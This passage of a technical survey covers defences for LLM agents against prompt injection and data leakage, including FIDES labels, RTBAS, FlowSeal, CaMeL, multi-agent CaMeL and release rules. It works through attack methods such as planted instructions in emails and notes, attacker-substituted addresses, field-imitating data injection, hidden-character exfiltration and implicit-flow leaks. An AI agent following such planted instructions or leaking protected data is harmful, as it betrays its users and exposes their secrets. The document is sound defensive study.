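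FIDES can also limit the answer to a certain type, such as yes or no, and add the type to the label. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight options contains at most three bits. A policy may allow such an answer from an untrusted source because the answer is too small to contain an instruction.

For example, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The separate model answers yes or no, and the planner's model reads that answer. If the answer is yes, the separate model copies the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could cause a false calendar entry, but could not use the email's text to make the planner's model call the mailer. Short answers protect secrets less well, because ten yes-or-no answers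 can distinguish 1,024 possible values of the sales total.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Costa and colleagues say their loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of one run's tool calls on the stored data. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two versions of the data look the same to an unauthorised observer. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) whenever d₁ =_L d₂.

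The test for explicit secrecy replays the tool calls from a run with one secret on data with a different secret, and the observer must not see any difference. Noninterference is stricter because its test reruns the whole agent, which might choose different calls. The search for restructuring consultants after a bad quarter therefore violates noninterference but not explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible call once the agent might have read a secret.

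Taken literally, their definition is even weaker than this suggests, because it treats the conversation as part of the program and so keeps each call's arguments fixed in the test. A tool that copies a private table into a public one violates the definition, but an agent that reads the secret figure 41.7 in one call and types it into the next does not, because the second call contains 41.7 whichever secret is in the database. The label check blocks this leak even though the formal property doesn't require it to, since the typed figure has the label of the context it came from.

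The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The labels are correct, and so are the lists of data that each tool can read or change.
- The user's messages, the developer's instructions, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.
- Outsiders cannot observe the queries to the model or its responses.
- The model always gives the same response to the same input. (This assumption is only for the formal argument.)
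- Attackers learn nothing from timing or the length of network packets.

A malicious tool can put hostile instructions in its own description, violating the assumption that descriptions are trustworthy. The software would then give those instructions the wrong integrity label and treat them as trusted. The rule about who may read a channel would still protect the sales total, provided the company counted the tool's operator among the readers.

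### AgentDojo, and what the checks cost

AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 ordinary tasks, such as making a reservation, and 36 attacker tasks. The benchmark puts the attacker's instructions into data that the agent reads while it works on an ordinary task. It then checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's.

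Costa and colleagues paired each ordinary task with every attacker's task in the same setting and ran the agents on GPT-4o. The table shows their main results. They inspected the successful attacks by hand and removed cases that the benchmark had misclassified. The completion rates are simple averages over the four settings for runs without attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
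|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84.3% |
| FIDES with its checks turned off | 21 | 60.6% |
| Simple taint tracking with checks | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 50.0% |

Simple taint tracking labels data but has no variables, so every tool result goes straight into the conversation. Both it and FIDES stopped all the attacks, but FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the difference was 16 points. In the travel setting, however, simple tracking completed 73 percent of tasks and FIDES only 41 percent. Many travel tools could run in an untrusted context, so variables helped little, and GPT-4o often used them incorrectly. With o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

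FIDES scored 34 points lower than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o. The paper emphasises a loss of only 6.3 points with o1, but the team measured that with the checks turned off, so it includes the effect of working with variables but not the effect of blocked calls. Some of those blocks are intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

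The labels made it easier to stop every attack, because the team marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no such list of future attacks. In these tests, FIDES also created variables only for untrusted data, not for secrets. The results are therefore good evidence that labels can stop hijacked actions, but they don't show how well an agent works when its variables hide confidential figures.

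### Label creep and ways to limit it

The message to the bank with the harmless date is a case of label creep, in which a label becomes too strict for harmless work. Variables prevent this only while the agent can work without reading the restricted data, but the mail agent has to read the total to write a commentary. The simplest remedy is to have a second mail agent, with an empty context window, write to the bank. This works only if the orchestrator has not read the total either, because otherwise its instruction to the second agent has the restrictive label too.

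When a single agent has to continue with a full context window, software can try to find out which parts of it the next step needs. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, do this in four steps:

1. A program called a screener selects the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to the next step.
2. The software combines the labels on those parts.
3. It removes every part whose label is more restrictive than this combined label.
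4. The model chooses its tool calls from what remains. If the combined label violates a tool's policy, the system asks the user.

For the message to the bank, the screener could select the delivery date and leave out the total. The software would then remove the total before the mail agent wrote anything. If the screener leaves out something the agent needs, the agent does worse work, but it cannot copy the missing information into its message. For the final reply to the user, the paper's pseudocode passes the full conversation to the model, but it should pass the shortened one to match the paper's definitions.

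Zhong and colleagues tested two screeners: a language model that judges which parts of the input matter, and a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input influences the output. On AgentDojo, both stopped every attack that violated the policies. Compared with an unprotected agent, task completion under attack fell by less than 1 percent with the language model and 3 percent with the neural network. Without attacks, it fell by 10 and 7.4 percent, respectively. Completion rates were much lower on Slack tasks, at 22 and 33 percent, because many of these tasks require the agent to act on text from untrusted websites.

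The team also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as credit card numbers. A system that asked for approval before every call interrupted the user unnecessarily in 11 tasks, the judge in 3 and the attention method in 6. The judge and the attention method each failed to ask in 4 tasks where they should have. On banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the cost and running time.

Siddiqui and colleagues published a related method, permissive information-flow analysis, in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the software looks for a smaller set of messages that leads to a similar response, then generates the response again from that set alone, so the new response gets only those messages' labels. Zhong and colleagues estimate that this takes 16 to 64 extra model calls for typical sets of labels. They also note that the method labels the response but doesn't check it against a policy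 before a tool call.

Neither method guarantees noninterference, because the decision about what to leave out can depend on the secret. Suppose sales are good, and the RTBAS screener marks the total as irrelevant to the bank. The software removes the total, and the message goes out. In a bad quarter, the screener might mark the total as relevant, so the software keeps it and blocks the message. The bank never sees the figure, but it can learn something about sales from whether a message arrives. Permissive analysis has the same weakness if the smaller set of messages is sufficient in a good quarter but not in a bad one. Simple taint tracking would block the message in both cases.

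RTBAS also weakens the guarantee against hostile text, because its screener reads that text. An attacker might use the text to make the screener leave out something useful, or include so much that the user gets constant approval requests. Once a user approves a blocked call, the labels no longer guarantee anything about that call.

### Leaks through ordinary requests

An outsider may not need prompt injection at all if the agent itself decides what counts as a disclosure. In September 2026, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested this with agents that hold someone's private records and talk to other people. In one scenario, Jane's agent knows the mental health diagnosis of a man named Mark, and his former wife Emily wants to learn it. The paper describes three attacks:

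- Emily shares a page about Mark and asks Jane to fill in her section, so the request looks like ordinary teamwork.
- Emily lists true and false records about Mark and asks Jane to delete the wrong ones. The records that Jane leaves are the true ones.
- Emily asks by email for a reply of one word, "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

The team first tried these attacks on agents instructed, in a detailed prompt, to check who was asking and wait for the owner's consent. Earlier attacks had extracted only 1.9 to 3.0 percent of the sensitive items from agents with this prompt. The new attacks extracted far more, apparently because the agents did not recognise them as requests for information and so never started the consent procedure.

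| Attack | Items leaked with the consent prompt | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting wrong records | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Using two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal, the paper's own defence, labels each private record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Code outside the agent tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows data to go to trusted recipients and blocks data going to known hostile ones. For other recipients, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the private records and outputs "safe" or "blocked". This model does not receive the conversation, so Emily cannot influence it by calling her request teamwork.

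The comparison is another remedy for label creep, but it weakens the guarantee more than RTBAS does. The FlowSeal paper proves that no text derived from a private record reaches an unauthorised outsider unless the checking model makes a mistake. One wrong answer can release a secret because the agent's message may already contain it, whereas a secret that RTBAS has removed can't appear in the message. Shim and colleagues report that the checking model sometimes misses paraphrases, and suggest that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

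The system was of little use without this model. When the team replaced it with a rule that blocked everything to unknown recipients, the agents completed none of the harmless tasks, because all recipients in this test were unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent. When the rule instead let everything through, the shared-page attack obtained 24.9 percent of the items. With the full system, the agents completed 72.4 percent of the harmless tasks, compared with 44.7 percent with the consent prompt.

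Agents using FlowSeal often failed to share information when sharing was right. In a test where the owner would have consented, they delivered 32.7 percent of the requested items, while agents using each of four other defences delivered between 61 and 86 percent. This was partly because the agents using FlowSeal asked for consent less often.

The team also tried the deletion attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts. The attack obtained 34.7 percent of the items from a system in which a language model advised on each disclosure, and none from FlowSeal. None of these tests covered prompt injection or compromised tools. The FIDES paper describes ordinary code that checks each tool call before it runs, although Shim and colleagues claim that FIDES leaves policy enforcement to the language model.

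### Labels in GitHub and Microsoft software

Microsoft and GitHub have added labels to several products, all of them still experimental. GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to code repositories, can now label the results it returns. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Once an agent has read both kinds, its context is treated as private and untrusted, and a policy can stop it from posting publicly. This would block the theft that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025.

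The labels are sent in `_meta`, an MCP field for additional information about tool calls and results. One label can cover a whole result or just one part of it, such as the text of a message. Software that doesn't understand the labels can ignore them. According to the documentation for the server's labelling package, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the package only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces them.

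GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, can do this checking. It keeps a label for the agent's context, updates the label after each tool result and sends it with the next call. It has built-in policies for selected tools from GitHub's server. According to Microsoft, it does not yet cover all tools or support other MCP servers.

For other servers, Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between them and the agent and adds the labels. Someone has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. In Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel, the code looks up the channel's members and compares them with the people allowed to read the text. If the context is trusted, the agent may post whoever the members are. If it is untrusted, the agent may post only if every member may read the text, and otherwise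 the software asks the user. This policy would not catch an agent that overshares by mistake in a trusted context, because it assumes that a release is intentional when no outsider could have influenced it.

Microsoft also suggests deriving policies from MCP tools' descriptions of themselves, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether it contacts outside services. This saves work but is unsafe if a tool is malicious, because its description may be false. A malicious tool could also label the hostile text it returns as "trusted". A company should therefore assign its own labels to anything from a server it doesn't control.

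Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has the most complete version, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May. It includes FIDES's variables and separate model, and it has three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity. A developer can set the highest level of data that each tool may send out and whether the tool may run in an untrusted context. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report with hidden instructions, then opens a file of passwords and tries to post the contents in a public comment. The framework allows the agent to read the file but blocks the comment.

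As of June 2026, this version was available only for Python. It asks the user to approve a whole tool call without showing all the labels involved, and its separate model can answer only one question at a time. Labels remain in force for the rest of a run unless the developer removes the data that caused them. A developer who uses several agents has to make sure every message between them keeps its labels, including messages that don't pass through MCP.

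### How wrong labels show themselves

A label that is too strict soon becomes obvious, because the system blocks useful work or asks for unnecessary approvals. For example, Costa and colleagues treat only an email's senders and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. An agent would then refuse to send the contents to a person who already has them.

A label that is too weak causes no error message. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but showed the amounts and dates, which it treated as trusted. The agent treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, even though anyone who sends a payment can choose its amount. In a test of RTBAS, the labels missed possible hostile instructions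 in the user's text because that text counted as trusted. GitHub's rule for private repositories has a similar gap if an employee pastes a customer's message into one.

Missing labels are at least as dangerous. According to the Microsoft announcement, Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's later documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. The change helps against hostile text, but both defaults treat an unlabelled secret as public. If the company forgot to label its sales database, the total could pass every confidentiality check. The developer can change the default to private, so that a forgotten label leads to a blocked call instead of a leak.

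Tools can also lose labels. Zhong and colleagues describe one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent could send the sales total to its own user, then read the message back without the restriction on the total. The company assistant's memory store would cause the same problem if it saved a note's text without its label.

A builder can look for these mistakes before relying on the checks. Agent Framework can track labels without blocking anything and log the calls its policies would have stopped. This mostly reveals rules that are too strict. To find rules that are too weak, the builder can add the invented sales figure, used earlier to search for copies, to the test database.

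| Mistake | Sign in the test |
|---|---|
| Secret without a label | The invented figure appears in data marked public |
| Outside text marked trusted | The context remains trusted after an agent reads a web page or a customer's comment |
| Label lost in storage | A note has fewer restrictions when an agent reads it than when an agent saved it |
| Tool without a policy | A call with the invented figure reaches an outside test address, and the log shows no block |
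| Label too strict | The log shows a block on a message that the recipient may read |

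## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent that plans

A label check can stop a hijacked agent from sending the sales total to a stranger, but the agent remains hijacked and may be useless for the rest of the task. Another approach is to prevent hostile text from ever reaching the model that chooses the actions. FIDES does part of this by hiding some tool results in variables. Other designs go further and have the model complete its whole plan before the system reads anything an outsider could have written.

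### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, so it can only return an answer. An ordinary program called the controller passes data between the two models.

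For example, a user asks for a summary of her latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

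If the email contains an instruction to delete all her messages, the quarantined model may follow it, but the result is only a bad summary. The privileged model could delete messages, but it never receives the instruction. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

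Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The pattern also depends on the user's request being trustworthy, which it may not be if she pasted in text from a web page. An attacker can still use a hostile summary to try to persuade her to copy her data into the attacker's website.

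### An address that the attacker chose

Suppose the finance manager asks the company assistant to mail the sales comparison to the company's auditor, whose address is in the notes of their last meeting. The privileged model plans to read the notes, have the quarantined model find the address, and send the comparison there. But outsiders can edit the notes, and an attacker has added a line giving a false new address for the auditor. The quarantined model returns that address, and the controller puts it into the call to the mailer. The assistant takes the actions the manager wanted, in the right order, but sends the unreleased total to the attacker.

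Researchers at Google DeepMind described this gap with a similar example in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a post about the paper, Willison (2025) wrote that the flaw was new to him. His pattern protects the choice of actions, but hostile text can still influence their arguments. Requiring the quarantined model to return a valid email address doesn't help, because the attacker's address is also valid.

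### CaMeL, step by step

The DeepMind paper's own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds checks on the arguments:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no tool results at this point.
2. An interpreter written for CaMeL runs the program. Where the program has to make sense of untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and states what type of answer it expects.
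3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others takes on their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with a security policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The paper calls these tags capabilities. They describe data, whereas the capabilities that Hardy proposed grant access to an object.

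For the manager's request, the orchestrator could act as the privileged model and write this program, shown here in simplified form:

```
total   = query_sales("2026-Q3")
pages   = search_web("latest quarterly revenue of Firm A and Firm B")
figures = ask_quarantined("Find both revenue figures", pages, type=two_numbers)
table   = compare(total, figures)
notes   = read_file("meeting_notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the auditor's address", notes, type=email)
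send_mail(to=address, body=table)
```

Suppose the company allows only the manager, the finance director and the auditor to read the total, and keeps their addresses in its own directory. The interpreter then tracks the values as follows.

| Value | Source | Who may read it | Could an outsider have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | Sales database | Manager, director, auditor | No |
| `pages`, `figures` | Web | Everyone | Yes |
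| `table` | Sales database and web | Manager, director, auditor | Yes |
| `notes`, `address` | Meeting notes | People at the meeting | Yes |

At the last line, the policy looks up the address in the directory. If the notes are intact, the address belongs to the auditor, and the mail goes out. If someone has changed the address, the new one doesn't belong to anyone allowed to read `table`, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the manager.

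The interpreter allows the web search even though the program has already fetched the total, because each value has its own label and nothing in the search query comes from the total. An agent with one label for its whole context window would have had to search first. The attacker can still cause some harm, for example by publishing a false revenue figure that ends up in the comparison.

### When the quarantined model holds the secret

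In this program, ordinary code makes the comparison, so no call to the quarantined model includes the sales total. It isn't always possible to keep sensitive data from the quarantined model this way. As Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a hijacked quarantined model still has whatever sensitive data the system gave it, and the attacker can control what it writes.

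In one of their examples, an assistant must answer an email with the information the sender wants, using the user's recent mail. The quarantined model reads the sender's message together with the private mail, and the plan already includes a reply to the sender. Hidden instructions in the message could make the model encode private information in the reply as invisible characters. Asking the user to approve the reply may not help, since she would see only harmless text.

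CaMeL's tags help because the reply inherits the restrictions on everything the model read. The sender isn't allowed to read the private mail, so the policy can stop the reply even if no one finds the hidden characters. But it would also stop a harmless reply, and if the system then asks the user, the decision depends on her again.

A builder can often avoid the problem by splitting the call. If the manager wants a commentary on the sales figures, one quarantined call can read the web pages and return two numbers, and another can write the commentary from those numbers and the total. The second call sees the secret total but no outside text. If the commentary has to discuss the competitors' explanations, some model must read the total and the untrusted text together. Its answer should go only to people who are allowed to know the total, as plain text without links or images.

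A company that hosts the privileged model receives the request but none of the tool results, while the host of the quarantined model receives everything that model reads. Willison notes that the quarantined model has the easier job, so a smaller model may be good enough and could run on the user's machine.

### Several planners in one system

The program above calls the mailer directly. If the company keeps its mail agent, the orchestrator has to send that agent an instruction, which may contain text from outside. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) showed that such instructions can defeat CaMeL even when every agent uses it.

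They built a system with an orchestrator, an SQL agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The SQL agent and the orchestrator kept the database's contents in variables, so their plans did not change. But the orchestrator then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

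The agents had no security policies in this test, so only the separation of the two models protected them. A policy on the mailer could have stopped the email, provided the data kept its tags when it moved between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents can be hijacked if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

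Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two inputs: instructions from the agent above it, and data from tools. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions, and the data arrives in variables that keep its tags. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

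The difference between 0.2 and 0.0 percent is small because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents. An attacker who knew about the gap would exploit it, as in the Slack example. The team also ran CaMeL in a system arranged like OMNI-LEAK and saw no leak in five trials. This is weak evidence because, even without a defence, gpt-4.1 leaked only once in about 20 queries there. A stronger reason to expect protection is that a poisoned department name cannot add a query for the private table to a finished plan.

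### What the policies add, and what they cost

DeepMind's researchers wrote that CaMeL effectively solves AgentDojo. Later tests by others show how much of this result comes from separating the models and how much from the policies. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each and three repetitions. The table leaves out the runs under attack that did not finish, and its completion rates are for runs without attacks.

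| Model | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, with policies | Successful attacks, no policies | Successful attacks, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

The policies cut the number of completed tasks by almost half and prevented only a handful of attacks. Garby and colleagues explain that few attacks were left to prevent because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would not include. For example, no plan for summarising recent payments calls the tool that sends money.

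Most of AgentDojo's attacks try to add an action, so its results don't show that the policies are unnecessary. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that change a value instead. The attacker's text imitates the punctuation that separates the fields of a record, so that a model mistakes part of an untrusted field for a trusted one. The results for 108 such attacks are below.

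| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with policies, also tracking implicit flows | 0% |

Separating the models stopped only about half of these attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The policies at first added almost no protection because a software fault removed the tags from values when the quarantined model extracted them from a tool's response. The strict version in the last row stopped every attack, though according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write outside a benchmark.

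Garby and colleagues found other places where CaMeL's interpreter loses track of data. One of them involves a branch that the program skips. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
check = True
good = True
if total > 40: check = False
if check: good = False
if good: search_web("champagne suppliers")
```

If sales are 41.7 million, the third line changes `check` and marks it as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `good` remains true and keeps its public label. The last line depends only on a public value, so the interpreter allows the search. If sales are 38.2 million, `good` becomes false and no search takes place. The search company can therefore tell whether sales were above 40 million.

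The code around the interpreter creates a second leak because it tries again when a program fails. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, and nothing tracks this information from one attempt to the next. A program written to exploit this could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. A privileged model working as intended is unlikely to write a program that exploits either leak, so both leaks matter most if an attacker can influence the plan.

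Garby and colleagues avoid such faults with a new language whose interpreter they verified by mathematical proof. Their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies. It could do more than CaMeL partly because its plans can declare in advance that a specific piece of untrusted data should be treated as trusted. It also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Two of its 1,296 attacked runs failed, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies and the attacker has replaced the file.

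### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

An agent told to "pay the bill in this file" can easily plan its steps, which are to read the file and then send money. Planning is harder when the task is "do what this email asks", because the actions depend on the email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. A system that always follows its first plan can therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail at ordinary work.

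They wrote 60 longer tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require new planning along the way. Each also requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Agents using CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. The agent also did much worse with Progent's restrictions than without them, because Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions among more than 30 tools.

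A plan can include branches for different situations, but their number grows quickly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo average 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, where any click may open an unexpected window, the paper's plans needed 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches.

Branches also give an attacker more options, because untrusted data can decide which branch of a CaMeL plan runs, although it cannot add a step. One banking task in Garby and colleagues' test asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model twice solved this with a loop that had a branch for every tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose any action, and without policies the attack succeeded both times.

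### How much to fix in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues hold that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can guarantee this, so they restrict what the agent can do. Their paper describes the dual-model pattern and several others, which differ in how much the system decides in advance.

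| Pattern | What hostile text can still change | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request | Any use of the results |
| The model fixes a list of tool calls, then carries them out | The contents of those calls | New steps in response to a result |
| A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document | Questions that need several documents together |
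| The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Values in the program, and which branch runs | Steps that the program doesn't include |

Even a short list of permitted tools can be dangerous. In one of the paper's cases, an assistant that tidies a user's files commits to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Hostile text can still direct it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. In another case, an agent writes a database query and the code to analyse the result, but never reads the result. Text in the database can't influence the agent, but the agent also can't notice if the query missed half the data.

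Other designs let an agent plan as results arrive. *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict, while it chooses one action, which tools it might need for the next. A later check uses this prediction to judge whether the next action is suspicious. The agent makes the prediction before it sees the result of the current action, so text in that result cannot influence the prediction. But the text can influence the next prediction, so an attacker could try to delay the attack by one step.

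*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a stricter rule. The agent can use all its tools until it first reads untrusted data, and then permanently loses those that an injection could misuse. The paper proves that this is enough against certain attacks that each try to trigger a single tool call. The proof does not cover tools whose replies depend on what the agent sent them, and a malicious tool can easily reply that way.

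### Checking authority when the agent acts

An agent can also read everything and propose whatever it likes, if separate software examines each proposal just before it takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes such a system, called CXI. It requires three kinds of authority for the same action:

- **Fields.** Untrusted text may not set a field such as the tool, the recipient or a file path. Trusted code can make an exception for one value in one field.
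- **Effects.** If the receiving system will execute the contents, as with a database command or a change to a program, trusted code must have approved that exact change.
- **The call itself.** The action needs a permission that works only once, so hostile text cannot cause an extra call or a repeat.

In the auditor example, trusted code could check the address from the notes against the company's directory and approve it as a recipient. That approval would not let the notes change which tool is used or trigger a second message. The comparison in the message body could still include text from the web, because the mailer does not act on the body.

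Santos-Grueiro reports no case in which an action took effect without all three kinds of authority. On AgentDojo, 199 of 720 runs completed the task safely. Those runs combine six experimental conditions, and only some used the full set of checks, so this is not a completion rate for CXI. The full set of checks allowed 204 actions. In a second test, a programming agent safely completed 231 of 400 tasks. Of the other 169 runs, 73 produced output that the software could not read, 61 lacked approval for the change, and 35 made an approved change that did not solve the task.

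The zero mainly shows that the software enforced its rules. It is no evidence that the rules were right. Such rules are hard to write: the policies covered 149 fields in 24 kinds of action, and a first audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious. The checks were still worth having, because the models often proposed forbidden actions. In one adversarial test, they chose an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases.

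CXI has a larger gap in keeping secrets, because it checks who influenced an action, not who may read the contents. It could stop the mail agent from writing to an attacker's address, but it would let an authorised message to the bank include the sales total. A company would also need confidentiality labels. CXI also does not let untrusted text freely decide the next step, since the call itself needs authority. It moves that decision from the start of the task to the moment of action, when the software knows the exact recipient and contents.

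### Choosing a design for the task

The quarterly comparison is a fixed workflow, because the steps are the same every time and only the figures change. A full plan suits it well. The company can have a person review the program once and then reuse it, which also removes the risk that a model writes a bad plan next quarter. (A stored plan needs protection of its own, since an attacker who can edit it controls every later run.)

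Handling customers' emails is different, because the next step depends on text that an outsider wrote. If customers usually want one of a few things, such as a copy of an invoice or a new delivery date, the plan can have a branch for each. The quarantined model picks a branch, and requests that fit none of them go to a person. The builder should assume that an attacker can trigger any branch, and make each one safe even then. The invoice branch should send the copy only to the address in the customer's account. If there are too many possible actions to list, checking each action and using confidentiality labels is more practical than writing one enormous plan.

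A system can also plan in stages, using restricted answers like those in FIDES. The privileged model writes a short program, reads the number or category it returns, and then writes the next program. An attacker can still mislead the model with a false number.

Open-ended research, such as finding out why a competitor's sales rose, fits none of these plans because the agent may choose each search based on the page it just read. The web research agent can plan freely if it holds no secrets and cannot act inside the company. Its report should go into a variable that only a quarantined model reads.

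The hardest case is research that needs the secret, such as explaining why the company's own sales fell, because the search queries can reveal the figures. The company can again finish the web research first. One agent, given only public information, collects a broad set of pages. A second agent then reads those pages alongside the figures, with no internet access and no way to send its answer to anyone who isn't allowed to see the figures. If the second agent needs a page that wasn't collected, a person who has seen neither the hostile pages nor the agent's suggested wording can write the extra query, or the company can accept a less complete answer.

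## Releasing information on purpose, and the leaks that labels miss

Suppose a bank has lent the company money on condition that quarterly sales reach 40 million euros, and the bank wants to know before publication day whether they did. The answer depends on the secret total, so sending it violates noninterference, and the label on the total would block it. The company has to answer anyway, so it needs declassification (a deliberate release despite the label) and a rule that limits what may be released.

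### Writing a release rule

Researchers usually classify such rules by what a program releases, who may release it, and where and when, as *Agent libOS* (2026) notes. In a system of agents, the rule should also cover what other agents may do with the released information and whether an attacker could have caused the release. A rule for the bank could look like this:

| Part of the rule | The bank's question |
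|---|---|
| What may leave | "Yes" or "no": were sales at least 40 million euros? |
| To whom | The loan officer, at the address in the company's directory |
| Why and when | To check the loan condition, once, after finance closes the quarter |
| Onward use | No forwarding and no copy in memory |
| Who decides | The finance manager |
| Attacker's influence | None on the decision, the threshold or the address |

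Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, attach most of these terms to the released data as a contract. A reference monitor checks the contract whenever an agent forwards, logs, stores or reads the data. The contract on anything an agent derives from the data cannot be broader than the original.

The system also chooses what to release from a list the developer has written. For the bank, the list might contain the exact total, a rounded total, and a yes-or-no answer. The system discards every option that does not answer the question and picks the least risky of the rest. If the developer forgot to include the yes-or-no answer, the system would release the rounded total.

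In one test, Xu and colleagues compared the contracts with software that only shortens the message. Both released the same text to the intended recipient, but only the contracts prevented unauthorised forwarding, logging, permanent storage and reading after the expiry date. Such contracts do not bind the bank itself, which can share the answer with anyone once it receives it.

### Robust declassification

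The requirement in the last row of the table is robust declassification, which means that an attacker may learn what the company has chosen to release but must not influence whether it releases information or which information it releases. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) recommends this condition over noninterference for programs that are meant to disclose something.

The formal definition compares runs, as noninterference does, but varies the attacker's text as well as the secret. Write obs(a, s) for what an outsider sees when the attacker supplies text a and the secret is s. A release is robust if, for any two secrets s and s′ and any two attacks a and a′,

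obs(a, s) = obs(a, s′) implies obs(a′, s) = obs(a′, s′).

No attack can then reveal a difference between two secrets that another attack would leave hidden. Suppose hostile text in an email persuades the assistant to use a threshold of 42 million instead of 40:

| Sales, in millions | Normal answer | Answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 38.2 | No | No |
| 41.7 | Yes | No |
| 42.3 | Yes | Yes |

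The normal answer is the same for 41.7 and 42.3, but the attacker can tell them apart, so the release is not robust. The normal answers for 38.2 and 41.7 differ, which is not a violation because the company meant to release that difference.

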